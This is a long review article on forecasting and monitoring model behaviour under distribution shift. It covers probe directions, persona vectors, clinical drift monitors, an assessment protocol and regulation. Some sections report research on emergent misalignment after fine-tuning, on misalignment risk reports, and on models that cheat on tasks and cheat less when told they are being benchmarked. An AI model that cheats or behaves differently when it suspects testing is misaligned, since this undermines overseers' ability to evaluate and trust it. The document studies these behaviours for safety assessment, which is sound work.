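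The advantage for Qwen3-Coder also has limits. Most of it came from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were often wrong. When comparing programs for the same problem, all the trained methods had an AUROC of about 0.62 in a new language. Changing from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks with software libraries reduced performance more than changing the language. Every trained method for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.49, while confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. When Campos and colleagues predicted whether the program itself was correct, rather than whether the model's verdict was correct, the causal methods no longer beat the best alternative under a change of language.

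### How the fitting data shape the result

Ribeiro and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the data used to fit the correctness direction. They used each direction to score four candidate programs for a task and counted a success if the correct one scored highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the results over many ways of fitting the direction.

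| Source of the fitting data | Mean accuracy on BigCodeBench | Mean accuracy on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, another set of programming tasks | 35% | 43% |
| Simple tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries, and HumanEval contains short self-contained problems. The source of the fitting data accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but only 18% on HumanEval. An assessor who had tested only on HumanEval would have underestimated how much the source of the fitting data can affect accuracy.

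They then tried to make the fitting data cleaner by using controlled pairs, each containing a correct program and a copy with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. An ordinary pair contains a correct program and a model's failed attempt, so the two may differ in style, length and algorithm as well as correctness.

On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to controlled pairs was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind, but only 19.6% accurate at choosing among the benchmark's four candidates. A direction fitted to ordinary pairs was 56.7% accurate at the same choice. Choosing the wrong layer caused some of the shortfall, and using benchmark data to choose it raised the controlled-pair direction's accuracy to 32.9%. On HumanEval the difference was much smaller, with accuracies of 47.6% for controlled pairs and 52.8% for ordinary pairs.

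Spotting a small fault in a copied program is apparently a different task from judging one written independently. High accuracy on held-out pairs shows only that a direction is consistent for one contrast, even if it is called a "correctness direction".

### Persona vectors as forecasts

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They found each vector by comparing the hidden states of a model prompted to show the trait with those of the same model prompted to suppress it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the vectors predicted and controlled the changes in character that followed fine-tuning on narrow tasks. Adding a vector to the hidden states strengthened the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the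 trait.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can produce bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then named Hitler as a dinner guest. The proposed explanation is that training can shift the model along an existing "evil" direction more easily than it can teach a special rule for code. Fine-tuning can have the effect of adding the same vector to every hidden state, and if that vector points along the evil direction, it also affects answers about medicine and politics.

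It may be possible to estimate how fine-tuning will change a model's internal states before training begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares a reading taken from the model before fine-tuning with the shift measured during fine-tuning on insecure code. The Pearson correlation was between 0.785 and 0.800 at all six checkpoints, from step 20 to step 375, so the reading accounted for a little over 60% of the variation. The correlation was about as strong at step 20 as at later checkpoints, which suggests that the starting weights largely determined where the shift would occur. The paper does not claim that the reading is specific to the task, and the same pattern appeared, slightly weaker, with an educational version of the data. The correlation therefore does not show that the reading could distinguish harmful training data from similar harmless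 data.

#### Following several traits during fine-tuning

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during finetuning. Every ten training steps, they measured how far each model's average hidden state on 115 neutral prompts had moved along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each model, they fitted a predictor of the misalignment rate on four datasets and tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

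The predictor had an AUROC of 0.989 on the new datasets. It missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it gave a warning at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the limit. This is closer to early detection than to a forecast made before training, and the predictor depended on labelled runs of the same model.

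The amount of movement alone predicted misaligned answers poorly. Two versions of Llama 3.1 had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Their full profiles across the seven traits differed, and the predictor could use that difference.

#### Behavioural tests as a rival

Anyone who forecasts a model's behaviour from its internal states should compare the forecast with simpler tests of behaviour. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured 24 traits in three models. They fine-tuned each model on 50 examples of one trait and recorded how the other traits changed.

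| Predictor of the changes in other traits | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction (how training for the second trait changed the first) | 0.18 |

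The second test requires no training and no access to hidden states, because a system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation. A correlation of 0.58 is a useful minimum for an internal measure to beat on the same task. The 0.79 for insecure code concerns a different quantity, so it cannot be compared directly with the 0.58.

Some of the changes would have been hard to predict. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so their results do not measure how much these effects vary between seeds.

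### Directions that persist while behaviour changes

Persona vectors would be of little use to an assessor if every stage of training replaced them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, except for humour, which had barely emerged by the end. The others may have formed even earlier, but the method works only on a model that can already write coherent text.

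The early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model when the researchers added them to its hidden states, even though the directions had moved a long way by the end of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining version (an angle of roughly 73 degrees). That still indicates a clear relation, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a similarity of 0.02 or less.

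The chat model expressed the evil and sycophancy traits less strongly after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but vectors from before that stage still worked. Finding the same direction before and after an update would therefore not show that the model's behaviour had stayed the same.

A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, but evil vectors taken from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version. Persistence should therefore be checked for each trait and model.

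### Shifts that the text does not contain

All these measures start from a text and the model's representation of it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that these measures can miss changes in facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and in information that a human reader could find in the text but that the representation has lost.

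Suppose one group of annotators labels sarcastic reviews negative and another labels them positive. The first group supplies 80% of the source labels but 20% of the target labels. A model that always answers "negative" falls from 80% to 20% accuracy on these reviews, although the texts, hidden states and answers stay the same. Only the mix of annotators has changed, which is a concept shift to someone who sees only the text but would be a covariate shift to someone who also knew the annotators.

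The usual correction is the earlier reweighting of source cases, applied to representations instead of inputs. Lin and colleagues add an allowance for what the representation omits:

worst-case target loss = reweighted loss + S · σ · ν.

Both σ and ν can be estimated from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the representation, and ν² is the average squared weight. S is the assumed strength of the omitted variables. It grows with how much they affect the loss, how much they differ between source and target, and how closely those two effects are correlated. If the reweighted loss is 0.20, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.2, the worst-case loss is about 0.25 when S is 0.1 and 0.44 when S is 0.5.

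The test used GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. The source was a well-known set of problems, and the targets were two altered versions, one with changes to surface details such as numbers and one with changes to the underlying logic. Reweighting alone gave estimates that were too optimistic for both, especially when the logic had changed. With representations from older models such as BERT, ν² was close to 1, so the reweighting barely distinguished the original problems from those with new logic. A measure of shift based on those representations would have wrongly indicated that little had changed.

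The allowance can cover the gap, but in this test the researchers used the target's correct answers to find the necessary S. Before deployment, an assessor would have to assume a value for S, perhaps after hiding some known features to see how much the estimate changes. A value that suits one task may not suit another. When the researchers trained models with the worst-case loss, the best results came with S near 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and near 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

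## Representation drift in models already in service

A deployed model's representations can change for two reasons. Input drift occurs when the model stays fixed but receives different inputs, such as images from a new scanner. Model drift occurs when developers update the model, so that it computes a different representation for the same input. An operator can tell the two apart by periodically running a fixed set of reference inputs through the model. If the reference representations have not changed, any change in the representations of live inputs comes from the inputs.

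Few studies follow models over time. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks that includes the breast-tissue and wildlife-camera images from earlier sections, tests each model on a fixed test set. In newer studies, drift and loss of accuracy have each occurred without the other, but there are too few of these studies to show how often this happens.

### Drift without a loss of accuracy

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, analysed 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital system took before and after COVID-19 arrived. They compared older and newer images using a classifier's outputs and representations from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The combined test detected a shift during the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC over 14 findings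 stayed about the same.

An average score can hide losses on particular findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. Their test detected a 40% increase in male patients when it used 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected no increase of any size they tried. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

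#### Movements that a classifier ignores

A classifier's final layer computes its scores as Wh + b, where h is the representation and W holds the weights. A movement δ in the representation has no effect on the scores if Wδ = 0. One can turn any movement v into a harmless one by removing the part that affects the scores:

v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv,

where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse (an ordinary inverse when one exists). If a single score has weights (1, 1), a movement of (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). This raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so the score stays the same.

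Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, applied harmless movements of three sizes to the representations of two chest X-ray classifiers. A drift test on the representations raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the scores raised none. The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. Across the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration, the representation test raised an alarm in 97% and the score test in 52%. Calibration improved in 22 combinations, so at least 20 of the representation test's alarms occurred where calibration had improved.

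The representation test could also miss harmful changes. In a follow-up with two other networks, Badea and colleagues moved the representations just enough to shift every score by a chosen amount. The four larger shifts all made the predicted probabilities less accurate and triggered the score test, but none triggered the representation test.

They also tested whether the amount of drift could predict harm under new kinds of alteration. The change in the average predicted probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities). Its mean error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm from other alterations. The representation measures did no better than that guess. For loss of AUROC, however, a representation measure had the lowest error, and the change in average probabilities did worse than guessing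 the average. An operator therefore needs to choose the signal according to the kind of loss that matters.

The two original classifiers had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The two networks in the follow-up exceeded 0.75 and also showed the contrast between representation and score alarms, so weak classifiers probably do not explain the contrast.

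#### Alarms without any drift

Sampling noise can trigger drift alarms even when the underlying population has not changed. Singh (2026, *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*) simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing daily batches at random from the same census data. One detector was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts each feature's values into bins and adds up (p − q) · ln(p/q) across them, where p and q are a bin's shares of the old and new data. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, but on fewer than two days on average with batches of 200.

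Small batches fill bins unevenly by chance. With ten bins and 50 people, this alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for each feature, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples directly, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size.

### Loss of accuracy with little change in the patients

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from systems in use. It covers four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months, during which the models and their alert thresholds stayed the same.

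| System | AUROC: validation / first six months / later | Calibration slope: validation / first six months / later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

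A calibration slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too far apart. At a slope of 0.71, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true odds ratio is about five. In systems A and B, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while AUROC hardly moved, so someone who monitored AUROC alone would have noticed the problem later.

All four systems got worse, but changes in patient demographics had little relation to the loss of calibration. The standardised regression coefficients for demographic changes ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and all the intervals included zero. The coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42. In most systems, data delays and changes in the available features also had stronger associations than demographics.

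Missing inputs are a form of input drift, so these failures did involve drift, but an operator who monitors only the patient population can miss it. Delays may be harder to detect than missing values. Yesterday's blood result looks like any other, so a comparison of input distributions could appear normal even though the model is using old information.

These are associations across at most 24 monthly observations for each system, and several things may have worsened together over time. The pooled analysis adjusted for time and still favoured the workflow measures over the population measures. Using the systems may also have lowered their measured accuracy. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. If staff respond to a warning and prevent the transfer, the prediction counts as wrong, so accuracy could appear to fall after deployment because the system was helping. Kopanitsa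 acknowledges that a model's use can affect the outcome labels, but the figures do not separate this effect from real deterioration.

#### When drift and loss coincide

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death within two weeks, and looked for shifts in the model's outputs. At one hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots), registered as shifts. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the change in D-dimer testing.

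A switch to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage did not register as a shift, so the size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether a detector will respond. Detection also depends on the time window. The COVID-19 period as a whole showed no shift, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020.

In another hospital dataset, the years before and after a new coding system for diagnoses formed two distinct groups. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, trained a mortality model on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on every year. The years grouped the same way by model performance as they did by data. This match is encouraging, but it rests mainly on one abrupt event, and any two measurements that changed at about the same time would match in the same way.

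Performance also fell over time in two tests on recorded data from outside medicine. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of an unchanged fraud detector fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four later periods. Retrained versions did somewhat better but also declined. The sharpest fall came when fraud became less common, which lowers precision even if the detector works as well as before. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), an attack detector trained on data from 2015 raised three or four false alarms an hour on data from 2017.

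### Measuring change after an update

Shesha is a score for the internal consistency of a model's representations. To compute it, one randomly divides the dimensions of the representation into two halves and calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in each half. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

Shesha = average over random splits of ρ(D₁, D₂),

where D₁ and D₂ are the distance matrices and ρ is Spearman's rho. A score of 1 means that both halves order the pairs from nearest to furthest in the same way.

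This score is a form of representation stability, but it does not compare two models. Suppose every dimension of one network encodes whether a text is about sport, and every dimension of another encodes whether its tone is positive. Both networks score 1, although texts that are close together in one may be far apart in the other. If an update turned the first network into the second, the score would not change.

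Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, therefore measures drift differently, though the paper also calls this measure Shesha. It compares the full distance matrix before the update with the one after it:

drift = 1 − ρ(D_before, D_after).

#### Drift between base and instruction-tuned models

Raju compared 23 pairs of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most pairs were a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. Each model processed the same 200 prompts. Two of the measures were CKA and Procrustes distance, which the earlier experiments on BERT also used.

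| Measure | Mean drift across 23 pairs | Correlation with accuracy loss under injected noise | AUROC for detecting loss after small weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shesha drift | 25.1% | 0.927 | 0.990 |
| CKA | 12.9% | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| Procrustes | 15.0% | 0.935 | 0.988 |

Shesha drift was about twice as large as CKA drift on average and about five times as large for Llama models, but the percentages are on different scales, so this does not by itself mean that Shesha is more sensitive. When Raju gradually added noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, Shesha drift crossed a 5% threshold before CKA drift in 19 of them, and the two tied in the rest. The difference was small: on average, Shesha crossed at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136.

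All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well. However, the degradation was artificial, produced by injecting noise, storing the weights at lower precision, and adding small LoRA weight changes. More noise moves the representations further and also does more damage, so almost any measure of movement will correlate with the loss of accuracy.

A real update may change a model's representations substantially and still improve the model. All 23 pairs of models had a Shesha drift above 10%, so a 5% threshold would have flagged them all. One pair consisted of two separately trained versions of Pythia, one of them trained on deduplicated data, rather than a model before and after instruction tuning. Their drift was 10.6%, less than in 21 of the other 22 pairs. A large drift can justify retesting an updated model, but it does not show whether the update made the model worse.

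#### False alarms

Raju counted a false alarm when a measure signalled drift but accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. The paper's chart gives false-alarm rates of 6.5% for Shesha drift and 38.7% for Procrustes, while its text gives 7.3% and 44%. Shesha drift therefore raised far fewer false alarms than Procrustes, but the text reports the same 7.3% rate for CKA.

Much of that advantage depends on the threshold. When Raju compared the measures at a 5% false-alarm rate, Shesha drift detected 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes detected 85.4%. An operator could therefore remove most of the sixfold difference by setting a higher threshold for Procrustes.

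#### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering means adding a vector to a model's representations to change its behaviour, as with the earlier persona vectors. Raju tested whether stability predicts how well steering works. For each sentence-embedding model, Raju trained a linear probe to classify texts, moved the representations along the probe's direction, and recorded the largest fall in the probe's accuracy. A larger fall counted as greater steerability.

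The split-half score, which needs no labels, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with steerability on artificial sentences. On real movie reviews the correlation was about 0.10, which chance could explain. The correlation was also not significant on the other real task, judging how two sentences relate.

A supervised version did much better, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. It measures whether texts with the same label are close together and texts with different labels are far apart. The Fisher discriminant, an established measure of class separation, had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95, so much of the supervised score's success comes from how well the classes separate. The supervised score kept some predictive value after Raju controlled for two measures of separation. All these tests measured the effect of steering on a separate probe, not on text that a language model wrote.

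### A robot model that forgot only in changed scenes

An updated model can keep its accuracy on familiar inputs while losing it on others. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found this in Pi0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They taught it ten simulated tasks in sequence, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. While it learned each new task, half of every training batch consisted of stored examples from earlier tasks.

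The study measured forgetting as the average fall in a task's success rate after the model learned later tasks. If the rate was 60% at first, then 20% and 0% after the next two tasks, the falls are 40 and 60 percentage points, so forgetting is 50 points. A negative value means that later training raised the success rate on average. The study also tested the same tasks with changes such as different lighting, camera angles or wording.

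| Set of tasks | Forgetting in familiar scenes | Forgetting in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Same object in different places | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Different objects | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Different goals | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| Mixed, mostly longer tasks | −0.036 | 0.16 |

A test in familiar scenes would have found almost no forgetting. In changed scenes, success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. Forgetting may have been lower on the mixed tasks partly because success started lower, leaving less to lose.

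Representations of familiar scenes also drifted little. In changed scenes, CKA showed the most drift in the part of the network that produces actions and very little extra drift in the part that processes images. An operator who checked for drift using only familiar reference inputs could therefore miss a change that matters in other scenes. The size of the CKA difference is uncertain because the researchers recorded the robot trajectories for familiar and changed scenes with different versions of the model.

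#### Information that the old readout could not use

Ruiz and colleagues then tested whether the model had lost the information it needed. They trained linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and the object from the model's representations. Probes trained in familiar scenes did well there but badly in changed scenes, often worse than always guessing the average position. New probes trained in changed scenes recovered much of the accuracy.

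The representations therefore still contained the positions, but in a form that the old probes could not decode. This fits the earlier distinction between point clouds that move and representations that lose information. It also suggests that retraining the final layers might restore some of the lost skill, though the study did not test this.

The probe results do not establish why success declined. Probes transferred from familiar to changed scenes did worst in more than 90% of the comparisons across tasks and checkpoints. The mismatch was therefore probably already present when many tasks were new and the model still had some success. It could explain the later decline only if it grew or if the model's action layers became more sensitive to it. The study also used one model, one random seed and simulated robots.

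### How much evidence comes from deployed systems

None of these studies tracked a deployed model's representations alongside its accuracy. Only Kopanitsa's followed the accuracy of models in routine use, and it measured inputs and workflow instead of representations. Kore and colleagues and Subasri and colleagues ran their models retrospectively on real hospital records. The tests by Badea, Singh, Raju and Ruiz used controlled changes or simulations, except for Raju's comparison of published models, which did not measure accuracy.

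Reports from working monitoring systems are also scarce, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes. One such report, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff track how often each algorithm runs, technical failures, scanner settings, patient demographics and user feedback.

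Several of the problems they found had nothing to do with how a model represents its inputs. One algorithm's weekly run count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so those scans no longer reached it. Another stopped receiving scans after a change to the technical infrastructure. Counting runs revealed both failures, but a representation monitor would have had nothing to measure because no inputs were arriving.

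## What an assessor can use before deployment

A hospital choosing a product or setting up a monitor has to base its decisions on correlations and false-alarm rates, but a statistic that is good enough for one decision can be nearly useless for another.

### What a correlation of 0.7 is worth

Suppose the accuracy of X-ray classifiers at new hospitals varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without any information about a particular classifier, the best forecast is the average, and its typical error is 10 points. If a stability measure has a correlation of r with accuracy at new hospitals, the typical error of a linear forecast is

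10 · √(1 − r²).

If out-of-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a stability measure correlates with it at r = 0.7, using the measure reduces the standard error of a forecast to 7.1 points, a reduction of only about 29%. If the errors are normally distributed, a forecast of 80% accuracy then has a 95% interval from 66% to 94%. Halving the original error would take a correlation of about 0.87.

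The same correlation is more useful for choosing between products. If the scores and accuracies are both normally distributed, the classifier with the better stability score is also the more accurate one in about 75% of pairs. Choosing the classifier with the best score out of five would give an accuracy 8.1 points above average, compared with 11.6 points for choosing the most accurate one.

Good products on a shortlist usually differ less from one another than the models in a study do. If their stability scores vary only a third as much, and the unexplained variation stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.31. Of two classifiers, the one with the better score is then the more accurate only about 60% of the time.

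### How many alarms are real

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 checks for drift, 5% of them involve a shift that harms accuracy, and the monitor catches 90% of these shifts. The table uses the false-alarm rates from Raju's chart, 6.5% for Shesha drift and 38.7% for Procrustes distance.

| Result of 1,000 checks | False-alarm rate of 6.5% | False-alarm rate of 38.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts caught | 45 | 45 |
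| Harmful shifts missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 62 | 368 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 42% | 11% |

If each investigation takes a day, investigating every alarm from the first monitor is worthwhile when each harmful shift caught saves at least 2.4 days of work. For the second monitor, each catch must save at least 9.2 days. Both monitors are less useful when harmful shifts are rarer: if only 1% of checks involve one, 12% of the first monitor's alarms are real, compared with 2% of the second's.

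With either monitor, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a harmful shift from 5% to below 1%. But this assumes a detection rate of 90%, which is hard to establish because measuring it requires a collection of shifts known to be harmful.

Labelling a sample of recent cases is a better way to follow up an alarm than waiting for a second one, which may not help. A harmless new scanner can trigger the alarm at every check, so false alarms may not be independent. If they were, two alarms in a row from the first monitor would raise the chance of a harmful shift to 91%.

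### Matching measures to tasks

| Task | Measures to consider | Access needed | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidate models | Source accuracy, then agreement between models if it follows a line | Outputs of several models; unlabelled target inputs for agreement | Correct rankings of similar models on earlier targets |
| Choosing stress tests | Probes for shortcuts, disagreement between seeds, the smallest shift that breaks the model | Representations, retrained copies or labelled subgroups, depending on the measure | Little, because the stress test checks the suspicion |
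| Setting monitoring thresholds | Changes in scores, missing inputs, representation drift | Live inputs and outputs; hidden states for representation drift | False-alarm and detection rates at the batch size in use |
| Supporting a safety claim | Stability only as one part of a wider argument | The model, its training history and independent access to the evidence | A proven limit on missed failures, under shifts not used in development |

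Of these uses, choosing stress tests is the one where errors matter least. If a probe can recover the medical centre from a pathology network's representations, an assessor has a reason to test the network on a new centre. If the network passes, the assessor has only run one extra test.

A claim that a system is safe requires stronger evidence than a ranking or a monitor does. A ranking requires only knowing which model is better, but a safety claim needs an upper limit on how often the system will fail, including under shifts that nobody has listed. No measure based only on source data can provide that limit without assumptions about the target. Staff can also find a monitor's mistakes by investigating its alarms, whereas a false safety claim may be discovered only when the system causes the harm that the claim was supposed to rule out.

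An assessor would also need a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a measure misses fewer than 5% of harmful shifts, they would have to test it on 59 harmful shifts and find that it detected all of them. For a limit of 1%, they would need 299. The shifts would have to be independent and resemble those that occur in deployment. Even *ODP-Bench* had only 29 shifted datasets in total.

Lee and colleagues argue that measurements of a model's internals count as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A safety argument that relied on this feature would have needed a test on both kinds of text.

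### An assessment protocol

The steps below put the inexpensive work first and keep the target results out of the design.

1. List the shifts the system is likely to meet and estimate how large each could be from local records. Include changes in how staff record data or define a diagnosis, as well as new patients and equipment.
2. Train copies with different random seeds where this is affordable, or ask the supplier for them.
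3. Measure stability on source data, using perturbations that imitate the listed shifts. Record the type and size of each perturbation and the model's source accuracy.
4. Test whether the measure predicts performance on shifts that played no part in choosing the measure, the layer or the perturbation size. Compare it with source accuracy alone.
5. Write down the thresholds and the response to each alarm before looking at any results from the target.
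6. Run the system silently at first if possible. Then monitor its inputs and scores, and regularly check a sample of labelled cases. Return to step 3 after every model update.

Three copies are too few for step 2, as the liver-scan model showed. With ten copies, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation between seeds runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value, assuming accuracy is normally distributed across seeds.

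In step 4, the assessor should hold out whole shifts instead of random examples. If the data come from five hospitals, a test on random images from all five shows only that the predictor works at those hospitals. Leaving out one hospital at a time tests it on new sites, but not on a new make of scanner if all five use the same make. Five hospitals also provide little evidence, because a predictor that chose between two models at random would pick the better one at four or more of the five hospitals 19% of the time.

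Step 5 follows Zaveri's frozen test and prevents the assessor from adjusting the rule to fit the results.

A hospital that cannot carry out every step can still run a silent trial. If a classifier is 85% accurate, a random sample of 400 labelled cases estimates its accuracy to within about 3.5 points with 95% confidence, while the margin for the forecast based on a correlation of 0.7 is 14 points. Stability measures are therefore most useful when labels are expensive or slow to arrive, or when the assessor needs to decide what to check first.

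### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figures and doesn't require any particular stability measure.

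These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA reports that the date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products or serving as their safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. This includes Article 15, which is in section 2.

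One reason for the change was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says this delay made compliance more burdensome than expected. Those standards will probably determine in practice what evidence of robustness a supplier needs. Until they are ready, a supplier can document which shifts it tested, but has no agreed list to test against.

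### Developers' risk reports

Developers of large language models also have to assess misalignment, which is a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the AI developer published in August, includes the claim that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this claim with four kinds of evidence:

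- experience with the company's earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- an analysis of the processes used to train the current models
- an alignment assessment of the current models

No heading in the report's misalignment section mentions representation stability, sharpness or agreement between seeds, though the alignment assessment could include such a measurement. Two of the listed limitations bear directly on forecasting: a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and awareness of being tested might be more common than Anthropic believes.

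#### How an outside reviewer judged the evidence

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

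This reasoning weakens as models become more capable. Forecasting a model's behaviour matters less while its abilities are limited, but once that limit is gone, the safety claim depends on the forecast.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

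METR later assessed a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, with greater access, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders could have the same difficulty checking a developer's safety claim if it were based on measurements of hidden states.

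In a June progress report, METR (2026) favours periodic assessments of companies over one-off checks when a model is released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its earlier trial of a company-wide assessment, which covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Periodic assessment fits the protocol's last step, since a measurement made at release may no longer hold after an update.

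### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the tests are the source distribution and ordinary use is a different, target distribution, even if the tasks are identical.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how telling a model it is in a benchmark affects its cheating on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

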